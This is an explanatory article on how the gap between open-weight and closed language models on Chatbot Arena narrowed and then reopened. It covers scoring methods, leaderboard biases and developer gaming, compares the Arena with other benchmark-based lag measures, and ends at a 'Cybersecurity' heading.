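# The narrowing gap between open-weight and closed AI models on Chatbot Arena in 2024

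## What did the AI Index measure, and how large is a gap of 1.7%?

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI language models by its visitors' votes. In early January 2024, the best closed model on its leaderboard (available only through its developer) led the best open-weight model (which anyone could download) by 8.04%. By February 2025, the lead had shrunk to 1.70%. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives both figures and says the gap "had nearly disappeared". The 2026 edition of this annual report on the state of AI reported that the gap had reopened.

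Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the web summary of the chapter, gives both percentages, and its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) reprints the chart behind them. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), an article by the journalist Nicola Jones that first ran in *Nature*, describes a "performance gap" of 8% and then of just 1.7%. Because of how Chatbot Arena computes its scores, the 1.7% figure does not mean that the best open-weight model had become 98.3% as good as the best closed one.

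### Open-weight and closed models

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Outsiders can use some closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, through an app or a paid interface. They have no access to others, such as Google's medical model Med-Gemini.

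Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source. Stanford HAI notes that open-source software comes with its source code and a license to use, study, change and redistribute it, whereas developers of open-weight models often withhold code or training data. The licenses of the open models on the Arena's leaderboard in December 2023 also varied. OpenChat-3.5 had a permissive Apache license, Llama 2 had Meta's own community license, and Vicuna-33B was for non-commercial use only.

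Chatbot Arena's policy also limits the public ranking to models that outsiders can access, whether as downloadable weights, through a programming interface or as a service (LMSYS, 2024). The AI Index therefore compared the best open-weight model with the best closed model available to the public, and a laboratory's unreleased models could have been further ahead.

### From votes to scores

LMSYS, a research collaboration that began among several universities including UC Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. The site later became a separate project called LMArena, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study critical of the platform. It is now called Arena.

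A visitor types any prompt. The platform picks two models and displays their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the models, declares a tie or rejects both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a later study of Arena votes, stresses that hiding the names keeps visitors from judging a model by its reputation. To keep the votes blind, the organizers filter out conversations containing keywords such as "GPT" or "Anthropic".

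*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that by January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and 77% were in English. Voters state a preference and do not have to check whether an answer is correct, so they may favor a pleasing style as well as substance.

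To turn the votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. It gives each model m a single coefficient, ξ, and supposes that m beats a rival m′ with probability

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(m′) − ξ(m))).

A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the recorded votes most likely. It uses all the votes at once, so the scores of two models that have rarely met can still be compared through the opponents they share. The platform shows closely matched pairs more often because they are harder to rank, and the calculation corrects for this by giving less weight to each vote on a frequently shown pair.

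The leaderboard shows these coefficients in the units of Elo, the rating system for chess. With A and B now standing for the two models' Arena scores, the same relation reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

The Elo scale differs from ξ only in its units, with one unit of ξ equal to about 174 Elo points. A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%. *Chatbot Arena compares chatbots side by side*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same values.

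The site first used a true Elo system, in which the winner's rating rose and the loser's fell after each vote, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the May launch post, describes. Elo suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years. That December, the organizers switched to Bradley–Terry. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update on new models and the rating method, explains that most language models stay fixed after release, so the order of the votes should not matter. The new method gave steadier scores and better estimates of their uncertainty.

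### The scores behind the two percentages

The AI Index reports that in February 2025 Google's best model, which was closed, scored 1,385, and the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was open-weight, scored 1,362. The gap was 23 points, or 1.69% of 1,362. The published 1.70% presumably comes from scores with decimals. The percentage is therefore the score gap divided by the open-weight model's score.

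For January 2024, the report shows a line on a chart but prints no scores. The models were probably OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) shows the top ten models from early 2024, also without printed values. GPT-4 Turbo was the highest-ranked closed model, and Mixtral, in seventh place, was the only open-weight model.

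The 2025 report also compares the best American model with the best Chinese one, which makes it possible to estimate the scores. It puts the American lead in January 2024 at 9.26%. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart drawn from the AI Index data, gives the same lead as 103 points. If 103 points are 9.26% of the Chinese score, that score was about 1,112 and the American one about 1,215. This fits the leaderboard of December 2023, where GPT-4 Turbo had 1,217. Assuming that the top American model was also the top closed model, a closed lead of 8.04% puts the best open-weight model near 1,125, about 90 points behind. Even an open-weight score of 1,150 would imply a gap of only 92 points.

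### Why the percentage has no fixed meaning

Dividing by a score makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Exam scores do, since a model can answer no questions correctly, and a model that answers 80% has done twice as well as one that answers 40%. Arena scores have no meaningful zero, because the formula above uses only the difference B − A, and adding the same number to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Chiang and colleagues note that the model is "invariant to addition", which is why they can set one coefficient to zero for convenience. The platform produces the familiar four-digit scores by stretching its coefficients to the Elo scale and adding 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this "a purely cosmetic transformation" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

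The 1,000 points that the platform adds to each score don't affect the win rates, but they do affect the AI Index's percentage. If the platform had added 2,000 instead, the scores in February 2025 would have been 2,385 and 2,362, and the same 23-point gap would have been a lead of 1.0%. If it had added nothing, the scores would have been 385 and 362, and the lead 6.4%.

| | January 2024 (estimated scores) | February 2025 |
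|---|---|---|
| Best closed / best open-weight score | about 1,215 / 1,125 | 1,385 / 1,362 |
| Score gap | about 90 points | 23 points |
| Lead as published | 8.04% | 1.70% |
| Lead with 1,000 added to every score | about 4% | 1.0% |
| Lead with 1,000 subtracted from every score | about 72% | 6.4% |
| Expected win rate of the closed model | about 63% | about 53% |

How quickly the gap narrowed also depends on how it is expressed. The published percentages fell by a factor of 4.7. They would have fallen by a factor of about 11 if 1,000 had been subtracted from each score, while the gap in points fell by a factor of 3.9. Part of the published drop came from higher scores, which increased the denominator. At the score level of February 2025, an unchanged gap of 90 points would have been 6.6%.

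A Chatbot Arena score means little by itself. On the first leaderboard, in May 2023, the small open model Vicuna-13B ranked first of nine models with 1,169 points. That December, a version of GPT-4 had 1,153. Vicuna's higher score does not mean it was the better model, because the May ratings were relative to the nine models listed, all of them early open models. Those nine ratings therefore averaged almost exactly 1,000.

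The narrowing is still real. The gap shrank in points, and the meaning of a gap in points does not depend on where the scale's zero is set.

### The gap as a win rate

Under the rating formula, a lead of 90 to 92 points in January 2024 meant that the best closed model could expect to win about 63% of comparisons with the best open-weight model. By February 2025, the lead was 23 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53.3%, where 50% would be parity. That is a large change, and a user trying a handful of prompts would be unlikely to notice the remaining lead.

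The organizers count a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the 53.3% combines the closed model's outright wins with half of the ties. If, for example, 30% of votes between the two models were ties, the closed model would win about 38% of the votes and lose about 32%.

The scores are also estimates, and the AI Index chart has no margins of error. The leaderboard publishes confidence intervals, which are wider for new models with few votes, and it ranks one model below another only if their intervals do not overlap. A lead of 23 points is probably large enough to keep the intervals apart. If the two models met directly and no votes were ties, roughly 900 votes would be enough to distinguish a 53.3% win rate from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level, and popular models collect thousands.

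Changes in who votes and which models are compared may distort scores more than sampling error does, and confidence intervals don't account for them. When LMSYS listed two versions of GPT-4 separately in December 2023, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. That 49-point difference is more than twice the gap between open and closed models in February 2025. Users may really have preferred the older version, but the organizers could not rule out that the mix of users and prompts had changed between the periods when the two versions collected their votes, or that the older version had benefited from not being compared with newer models.

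A small gap among Arena voters may be larger among people who check the answers, because careless votes and overlooked errors pull results toward an even split. To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley re-judge a sample of comparisons blind, checking facts with a search engine. Arena users and the two expert judges all preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the users did so 76.3% of the time and the experts 82.5% and 89.4%.

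An overall win rate can also hide large differences between tasks. In a small test in the same paper, with 30 prompts per topic and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge instead of human voters, GPT-4 beat the open-weight Llama 2 70B 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of the time on movie recommendations. An overall win rate of 53% in February 2025 could therefore mean either near-parity on every task or a clear lead on hard prompts, diluted by many easy ones.

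### One pair of scores, two findings

The AI Index compares one closed model with one open-weight model at each date, so a single release can move the result. In the report's January 2025 top ten, the only open-weight model was DeepSeek-V3, in seventh place, where Mixtral had been a year earlier. Over that year, the first model's lead over the tenth fell from 11.9% to 5.4%, but open-weight models did not reach a score of 1,362 until DeepSeek's next entry. Voronoi credits the catch-up largely to DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model.

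A chart of selected developers in the same report shows how much the narrow gap depended on DeepSeek. In February 2025, DeepSeek's best model was 4 points behind OpenAI's and 78 ahead of Anthropic's. Meta, the other prominent publisher of open weights in the chart, scored 1,269. If Meta's model had been the best open-weight model, Google's lead would have been 116 points, or 9.1%, which is larger than the gap in January 2024. This comparison somewhat overstates the dependence on DeepSeek, because the chart leaves out Alibaba and other developers of open-weight models that may have scored higher than Meta.

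The report also puts the American lead over China on Chatbot Arena in February 2025 at 1.70%. This matches the gap between closed and open-weight models because both figures compare the same two models. Google's model was both the best closed model and the best American one, and DeepSeek's was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one. The American lead is therefore not independent evidence for the closed lead, and an error in either model's score would change both by the same amount. In January 2024, the two comparisons involved different models, and the gaps were 8.04% between closed and open-weight models and 9.26% between American and Chinese ones.

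## Does Chatbot Arena compare open and closed models fairly?

Arena scores measure voters' preferences. A gap in scores reflects a gap in capability only if voters prefer better answers, and it compares open and closed models fairly only if both compete on equal terms. Critics have challenged both conditions. Even if a bias distorts the gap on a given date, it can explain why the gap shrank during 2024 only if it changed over the year or affected the leading models differently at the dates being compared.

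### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, the organizers examined why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. They found that presentation explained part of it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their remedy, style control. The method counts four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It then adds these features to the rating formula as extra terms:

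P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(B) − ξ(A) − γ₁z₁ − γ₂z₂ − γ₃z₃ − γ₄z₄)).

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters give to it. For length, z starts from the difference divided by the sum, so 20 extra tokens count for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). The weights and the models' coefficients are estimated together from the same votes. The style-controlled leaderboard shows only the coefficients, which estimate how the models would fare if their answers matched in length and formatting.

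Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the organizers scaled the features in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained the equivalent of 43 Arena points, nearly twice the gap between open and closed models in February 2025.

The style adjustment did not consistently favor open or closed models. Among closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from sixth to 18th. The highest-ranked open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, stayed sixth overall and rose from fourth to third on hard prompts. Style bias therefore affected the rankings in 2024, and it could widen or narrow the gap depending on how the leading model of each kind wrote.

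Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each model's answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Once the method accounted for tone and emojis, xAI's closed Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped, while the closed Claude 3.7 rose. Those models date from early 2025, so the analysis does not show how much tone mattered in January 2024. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers and found that style could outweigh factual accuracy.

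Style control can also discount quality. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. In that case, adjusting for length also removes some of the credit for the better answer.

### February 2025, estimated twice

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses style-controlled scores, exported from the Arena's historical leaderboard in March 2026. In this data, the leading American model in February 2025 was OpenAI's closed o1, with 1,405 points, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400. The 2025 edition, which presumably used unadjusted scores, had Google's best model at 1,385 and DeepSeek's at 1,362 for the same month. The gap is 23 points in the 2025 edition and 5 in the 2026 edition, and the leader changes from Google to OpenAI.

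A 5-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.7%. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 18,500 direct votes, not counting ties, so the new figures are effectively a draw.

The change comes almost entirely from Google. OpenAI's best model led DeepSeek's by 4 points in the 2025 edition and 5 in the 2026 edition, while Google's lead over DeepSeek fell from 23 points to at most 5. Style control would have this effect if Google's model had won more votes than its rivals through the length or formatting of its answers, in which case voters' style preferences had widened the published gap.

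Style bias may not account for all of the 18-point difference between the two estimates. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several other changes after February 2025. In July 2025, the platform tightened its limits on repeated prompts, which exclude about 10% of votes. It also strengthened its filter for conversations that reveal a model's identity and changed how it weights comparisons. In September, it began excluding users with anomalous voting patterns, and in January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently. If the exported history reflects refitted scores, these changes and any votes cast after February 2025 could have affected the older results.

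### Easy prompts

Easy prompts dilute a model's lead on harder ones, and style control does not correct for this. Arena classifies about a third of its prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level, and it reports that the expert prompts separate models more sharply. If voters had split evenly on the easier two-thirds in February 2025, Google's model would have needed to win about 60% of comparisons on the hard third to reach an overall win rate of 53.3%. That is equivalent to a lead of 70 points on the hard prompts, instead of 23 overall.

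This dilution shrinks the gap at any date, including the start and end of the 2024 comparison. It is less clear whether the dilution grew during the year. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that the share of mathematics, coding and longer conversations increased over time, which should have made differences easier to see. But as models improve, more of them can answer any given prompt well, which should make differences harder to see.

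Work on long documents hardly appears on the platform because it capped prompts at 12,000 characters. Differences between models can be large on such work. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports a test of story comprehension on texts of 120,000 tokens, in which Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6% and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored 28.1%.

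### Private tests and the best of several scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examines whether developers compete on equal terms. Shivalika Singh and 12 co-authors, most of them at the AI company Cohere, analyzed about 2 million comparisons and records of 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Cohere has its own open-weight models on the leaderboard, which the researchers disclose. To find unannounced models, they collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The answers can be wrong, so the counts of unannounced models are approximate.

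The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested in March 2025, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Only one of Google's tests involved an open-weight model, Gemma 3. A developer could test several variants, see their scores and publish only the best one.

This practice inflates scores even if every variant is equally good. Suppose that five variants all have a true score of 1,350. Because votes are noisy, they might come out at 1,341, 1,347, 1,352, 1,355 and 1,364. By publishing only the last, the developer gains 14 points without improving the model. The expected gain grows with the number of variants and falls with the number of votes:

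| Identical variants tested | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

These values assume evenly matched opponents and no ties. The inflation shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model has 3,000 votes that inflate its rating by 13 points and then collects 9,000 new ones, about 3 points of inflation remain.

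The researchers' own simulations produced larger gains, which the paper puts at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Much larger gains require variants that really differ in how much voters like them, and LMArena regards finding the best of these as a benefit of testing. That defense is fair when the developer releases the variant it tested, although the winner is only the best by the taste of Arena voters.

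The researchers also tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replies, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four, but a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from that chance. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

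LMArena also denies favoring large companies. It says that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also says its rules on private tests had been public since March 2024. In those rules, LMSYS allowed anonymous tests with privately reported results but did not mention entering several variants at once. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in mid-2025, explicitly permits this. In September 2025, the platform began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until the models receive enough votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) keeps both rules. The platform has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score.

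Private testing widens the measured gap if the leading closed developer uses it more than the leading open-weight one. If Google's February 2025 entry was the best of ten equally good variants, luck could explain 10 to 17 points of its 23-point lead until new votes came in. The evidence for 2024 is circumstantial, and nobody has published a count of variants for that year. The rules allowed private tests, and LMArena (2025) counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations by April 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also points to November 2024, when Google took first place on the 14th, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it with another version on the 21st.

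### Who receives the votes and prompts

Closed models took part in more comparisons than open ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that they received between 54.3% and 70.1% of the data in each month from January 2024 to March 2025. Over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

LMArena objects that open models had 40.9% of comparisons, not 8.8%. The two sides mostly disagree about definitions, since the researchers' two open categories add up to 38.6%. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

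The concern is that developers can learn from the Arena's prompts, not that extra votes raise a model's score, since votes by themselves only make the score more precise. A company that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt the Arena sends to that model. When an outside company hosts an open-weight model, its developer has to rely on public releases or request a 20% share of the prompts. Old prompts are useful because some recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

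To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when it made up 30% of the training data, and 49.9% when it made up 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the training had not improved the model in every area.

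LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result does not show a similar gain on the live leaderboard. This limits what the experiment can establish, although ArenaHard rankings are close to the Arena's. The experiment also compares a model trained on Arena data with one trained on none, but all developers could use the data the platform released publicly. A large closed developer's advantage over DeepSeek would therefore depend on the extra private data, and no one has measured how much that data helps.

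Unequal access to Arena data would widen the gap between open and closed models. Access was unequal throughout 2024, but there is no direct evidence of which developers trained on their private share of the data or how much they gained from it. Since July 2025, LMArena has promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but it shares only some of the prompts and answers, which are the most useful part for training.

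### Removed models

The platform regularly stops showing older models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from comparisons without notice, while the official list of retired models had 47 entries. By spring 2025, the platform had retired or sidelined 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones.

Removing a model can change how the others rank when users' prompts change over time. In one simulation, the researchers gave four models different strengths on two kinds of task and gradually shifted the prompts from the first kind to the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When the researchers removed D halfway through, its early defeats still counted but it could not win on the new tasks, and the final ranking of all four models changed.

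The direction of this bias in the AI Index figures is unknown. An open-weight model removed before the tasks it does best became common would have too low a score, which would widen the gap, but the opposite is equally possible. The effect on the published gap is probably small, because the AI Index compares the leading models at each date and removals mostly affect older ones. The removal rates come from March and April 2025, although many of the removals must have happened earlier.

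LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and has kept a public list of them since June 2025. In July 2025 it also changed how it weights comparisons, partly because retired models can't collect more votes.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta, an open-weight developer, faced the most prominent accusation of gaming the leaderboard. It announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, which it attributed to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but Meta had released a different model for download. With style control, the experimental version fell to fifth, as The Decoder reports, and the downloadable model later ranked 32nd. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons.

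LMArena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog and dates it to April 8 (Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled its entry "Experimental".

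Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He attributed the model's uneven performance to services that had not yet set it up properly. Meta also disputed the claims about specialized variants, according to Stanford HAI. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company later admitted using unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder.

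Inflating an open-weight model's score shrinks the measured gap. But Meta's known private tests and the Llama 4 launch both came after February 2025, so they cannot explain the 1.70% figure, which depended on DeepSeek's model. Open weights also made it easier to check Llama 4's score, because LMArena could run the downloadable model itself and compare the results. With a closed model, outsiders have to trust that the version the developer provides is the one that voters judged. Arena now requires written confirmation that any model appearing on the site before its public release is identical to the released version.

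## Did the gap stay closed, and do other measures agree?

The gap did not stay closed. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index tracks the best closed and best open-weight models on the Arena from May 2023 to March 2026. The closed models' lead fell from 174 points to 7 by August 2024, after the releases of Mixtral, WizardLM and Llama 3.1 405B, and then grew to 49.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap | Expected win rate of the closed model |
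|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 174 points | 73% |
| August 2024 | not stated | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 points | 51% |
| February 2025 | o1 (1,405) | DeepSeek-R1 (1,400) | 5 points | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | GLM-5 (1,454) | 49 points | 57% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) | Kimi K3 (1,488) | 39 points | 56% |

The 2026 edition gives the March lead as 3.4% in its text and 3.3% in its highlights. Both figures fit the same 49-point lead, which is 3.37% of GLM-5's score and 3.26% of Claude's.

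The February 2025 row shows a gap of 5 points, less than the 7 points of August 2024. This fits poorly with the edition's account, in which the gap closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. Stanford HAI attributes the reopening to new closed models such as OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025. The most likely explanation is that the gap nearly closed twice. It would have reopened with o1-preview, nearly closed again with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and reopened by the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If so, the 1.70% gap in the 2025 edition was measured near a low point that lasted about two months at most.

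By March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was well behind them. DeepSeek's best model had 1,424 points, 57 fewer than OpenAI's. In February 2025, the difference had been only 5 points. The gap between American and Chinese models was also no longer the same as the gap between closed and open models. The best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, must have been closed, because it scored 10 points more than the best open-weight model.

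The November figures, for the week ending November 22, come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the Arena's weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked 22nd. It was the highest-ranked Chinese model, and no open-weight model from another country appears to have ranked above it. Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,503 points in both this ranking and the AI Index, which suggests that the two scales match.

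Kimi K3's score has barely changed since the summer. IT之家 reported that at the start of August it had 1,485 points and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 1,509. The gap was therefore 24 points, or 13 if Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, then at 1,496, counts as open-weight. By mid-October, Kimi K3 had 1,488 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 1,525, a gap of 37, according to 杨 (2026), in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*. The gap widened in the autumn because Google released stronger models.

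### Score gap and time lag

A score gap is the difference in score between the leading open-weight and closed models on a given day, while a time lag is how much earlier a closed model first reached the open-weight model's level. One can grow while the other shrinks.

The score gap and the time lag between open-weight and closed models can move in opposite directions. For example, if closed models gain 10 points a month and the best open-weight model is 40 points behind, it is at the level closed models reached four months earlier. If a year later closed models gain only 3 points a month and the gap is 24 points, the gap has shrunk by 40% but the lag has doubled to eight months. If closed models had instead sped up to 20 points a month, a larger gap of 60 points would have meant a lag of only three months.

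The Arena in 2026 resembles the slow case. The top closed score rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or 7 to 8 points a month, but by 24 points from March to November 2026, or about 3 a month. In November, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, still scored below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on February 5. Kimi K3 was therefore more than nine months behind by Arena votes, even though its expected win rate against the leader was 44%.

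That lag is probably a poor guide to capability, because the Arena's main ranking now reflects little of the progress that shows up in other tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered the November ranking with 1,503 points, the same as Opus 4.6. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,482, slightly fewer than the older Kimi K3. Yet it did better than Kimi K3 on Agent Arena, a separate ranking based on signals from real work sessions, such as users' corrections and failed commands. Its estimated improvement over the average model there was 5.1%, compared with 0.9% for Kimi K3, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026).

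### Lags on combined benchmarks

Benchmarks with checkable answers don't depend on voters' taste. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 ECI points.

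Epoch's index, like the Arena, shows that the gap nearly closed in the summer of 2024. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the analysis for the year so far and found an average lag of four months and a score gap of 8 points. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag for each day was the number of days since that date, and Epoch AI averaged these lags over the whole period.

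To decide whether a model was significantly better, they repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. An open-weight model had "plausibly caught up" if it beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule favors open-weight models, since a model can lose most of the recalculations and still count as level. In the 2025 analysis, which also ignored differences that were not statistically significant, DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126.

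If Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the earlier leader's, the average lag for 2026 would be six months instead of four. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, had 153.5, so under this stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The six-month figure better reflects when closed models first reached a given level, while the four-month figure allows for the chance that a small difference in scores is noise.

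The change from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Four months is within the confidence interval of the earlier estimate, and Epoch averaged over levels of capability for the earlier estimate but over days for the later one.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimates. First, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize more aggressively for the public ones. Second, the leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, and a model without enough public results gets no ECI score. The Arena's public ranking also leaves out unreleased models.

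In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, used another combined scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. He chose it because the better-known Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score.

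Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 are the two models that came within 7 points of the lead on the Arena, but by this method they were 71 and 130 days behind on benchmarks when they were released. Those lags match the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and o1-preview on September 12, 2024, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 had the smaller score gap on the Arena but the longer lag on the index.

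The result for Llama 3.1 405B also shows how much the matching rule matters. Epoch treated the model as level with the best closed model of its day, while Raschka put it more than two months behind. But their underlying data may not differ much. In Epoch's 2025 ECI scores, Llama has 128.1 points and the first GPT-4o has 128.4, so a strict comparison would also place Llama just behind a model from May 2024.

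In the most recent result, for December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, but the lag always grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Lags measured at release are therefore low points, which is partly why they look shorter than Epoch's averages over every day.

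The lag also depends on which open-weight models are considered. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on December 3, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone limited to American open-weight models would have faced a lag of about six months.

The trend can also depend on which index is used. In the forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a chart of lags based on the ECI differs noticeably from an earlier one based on an Artificial Analysis index.

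### When a test is too easy

The 2025 AI Index supported its Arena finding with results from the knowledge test MMLU, where the closed models' lead fell from 15.9 percentage points to 0.1. That drop is limited evidence of convergence because MMLU had become too easy for the leading models. When scores approach the top of a test, the test can no longer separate the models, a problem known as saturation.

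Suppose one model's odds of answering any question correctly are always three times another's. If the weaker model gets 50% right, the stronger one gets 75%, a gap of 25 points. If the weaker model improves to 95%, the stronger one reaches 98.3%, and the gap shrinks to 3.3 points even though the ratio between their odds has not changed.

Faulty questions make this worse, because a correct answer can be marked wrong when the official answer is incorrect. A review cited by Stanford HAI found invalid questions in all nine widely used benchmarks it examined, with rates from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

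The MMLU result still shows progress, since an open-weight model had to become much better to reach the top of the scale, but it cannot show whether closed models were further ahead on harder material. The same caution applies to any single benchmark and is a reason to prefer scales such as the ECI, which combine easier and harder tests.

### Cybersecurity

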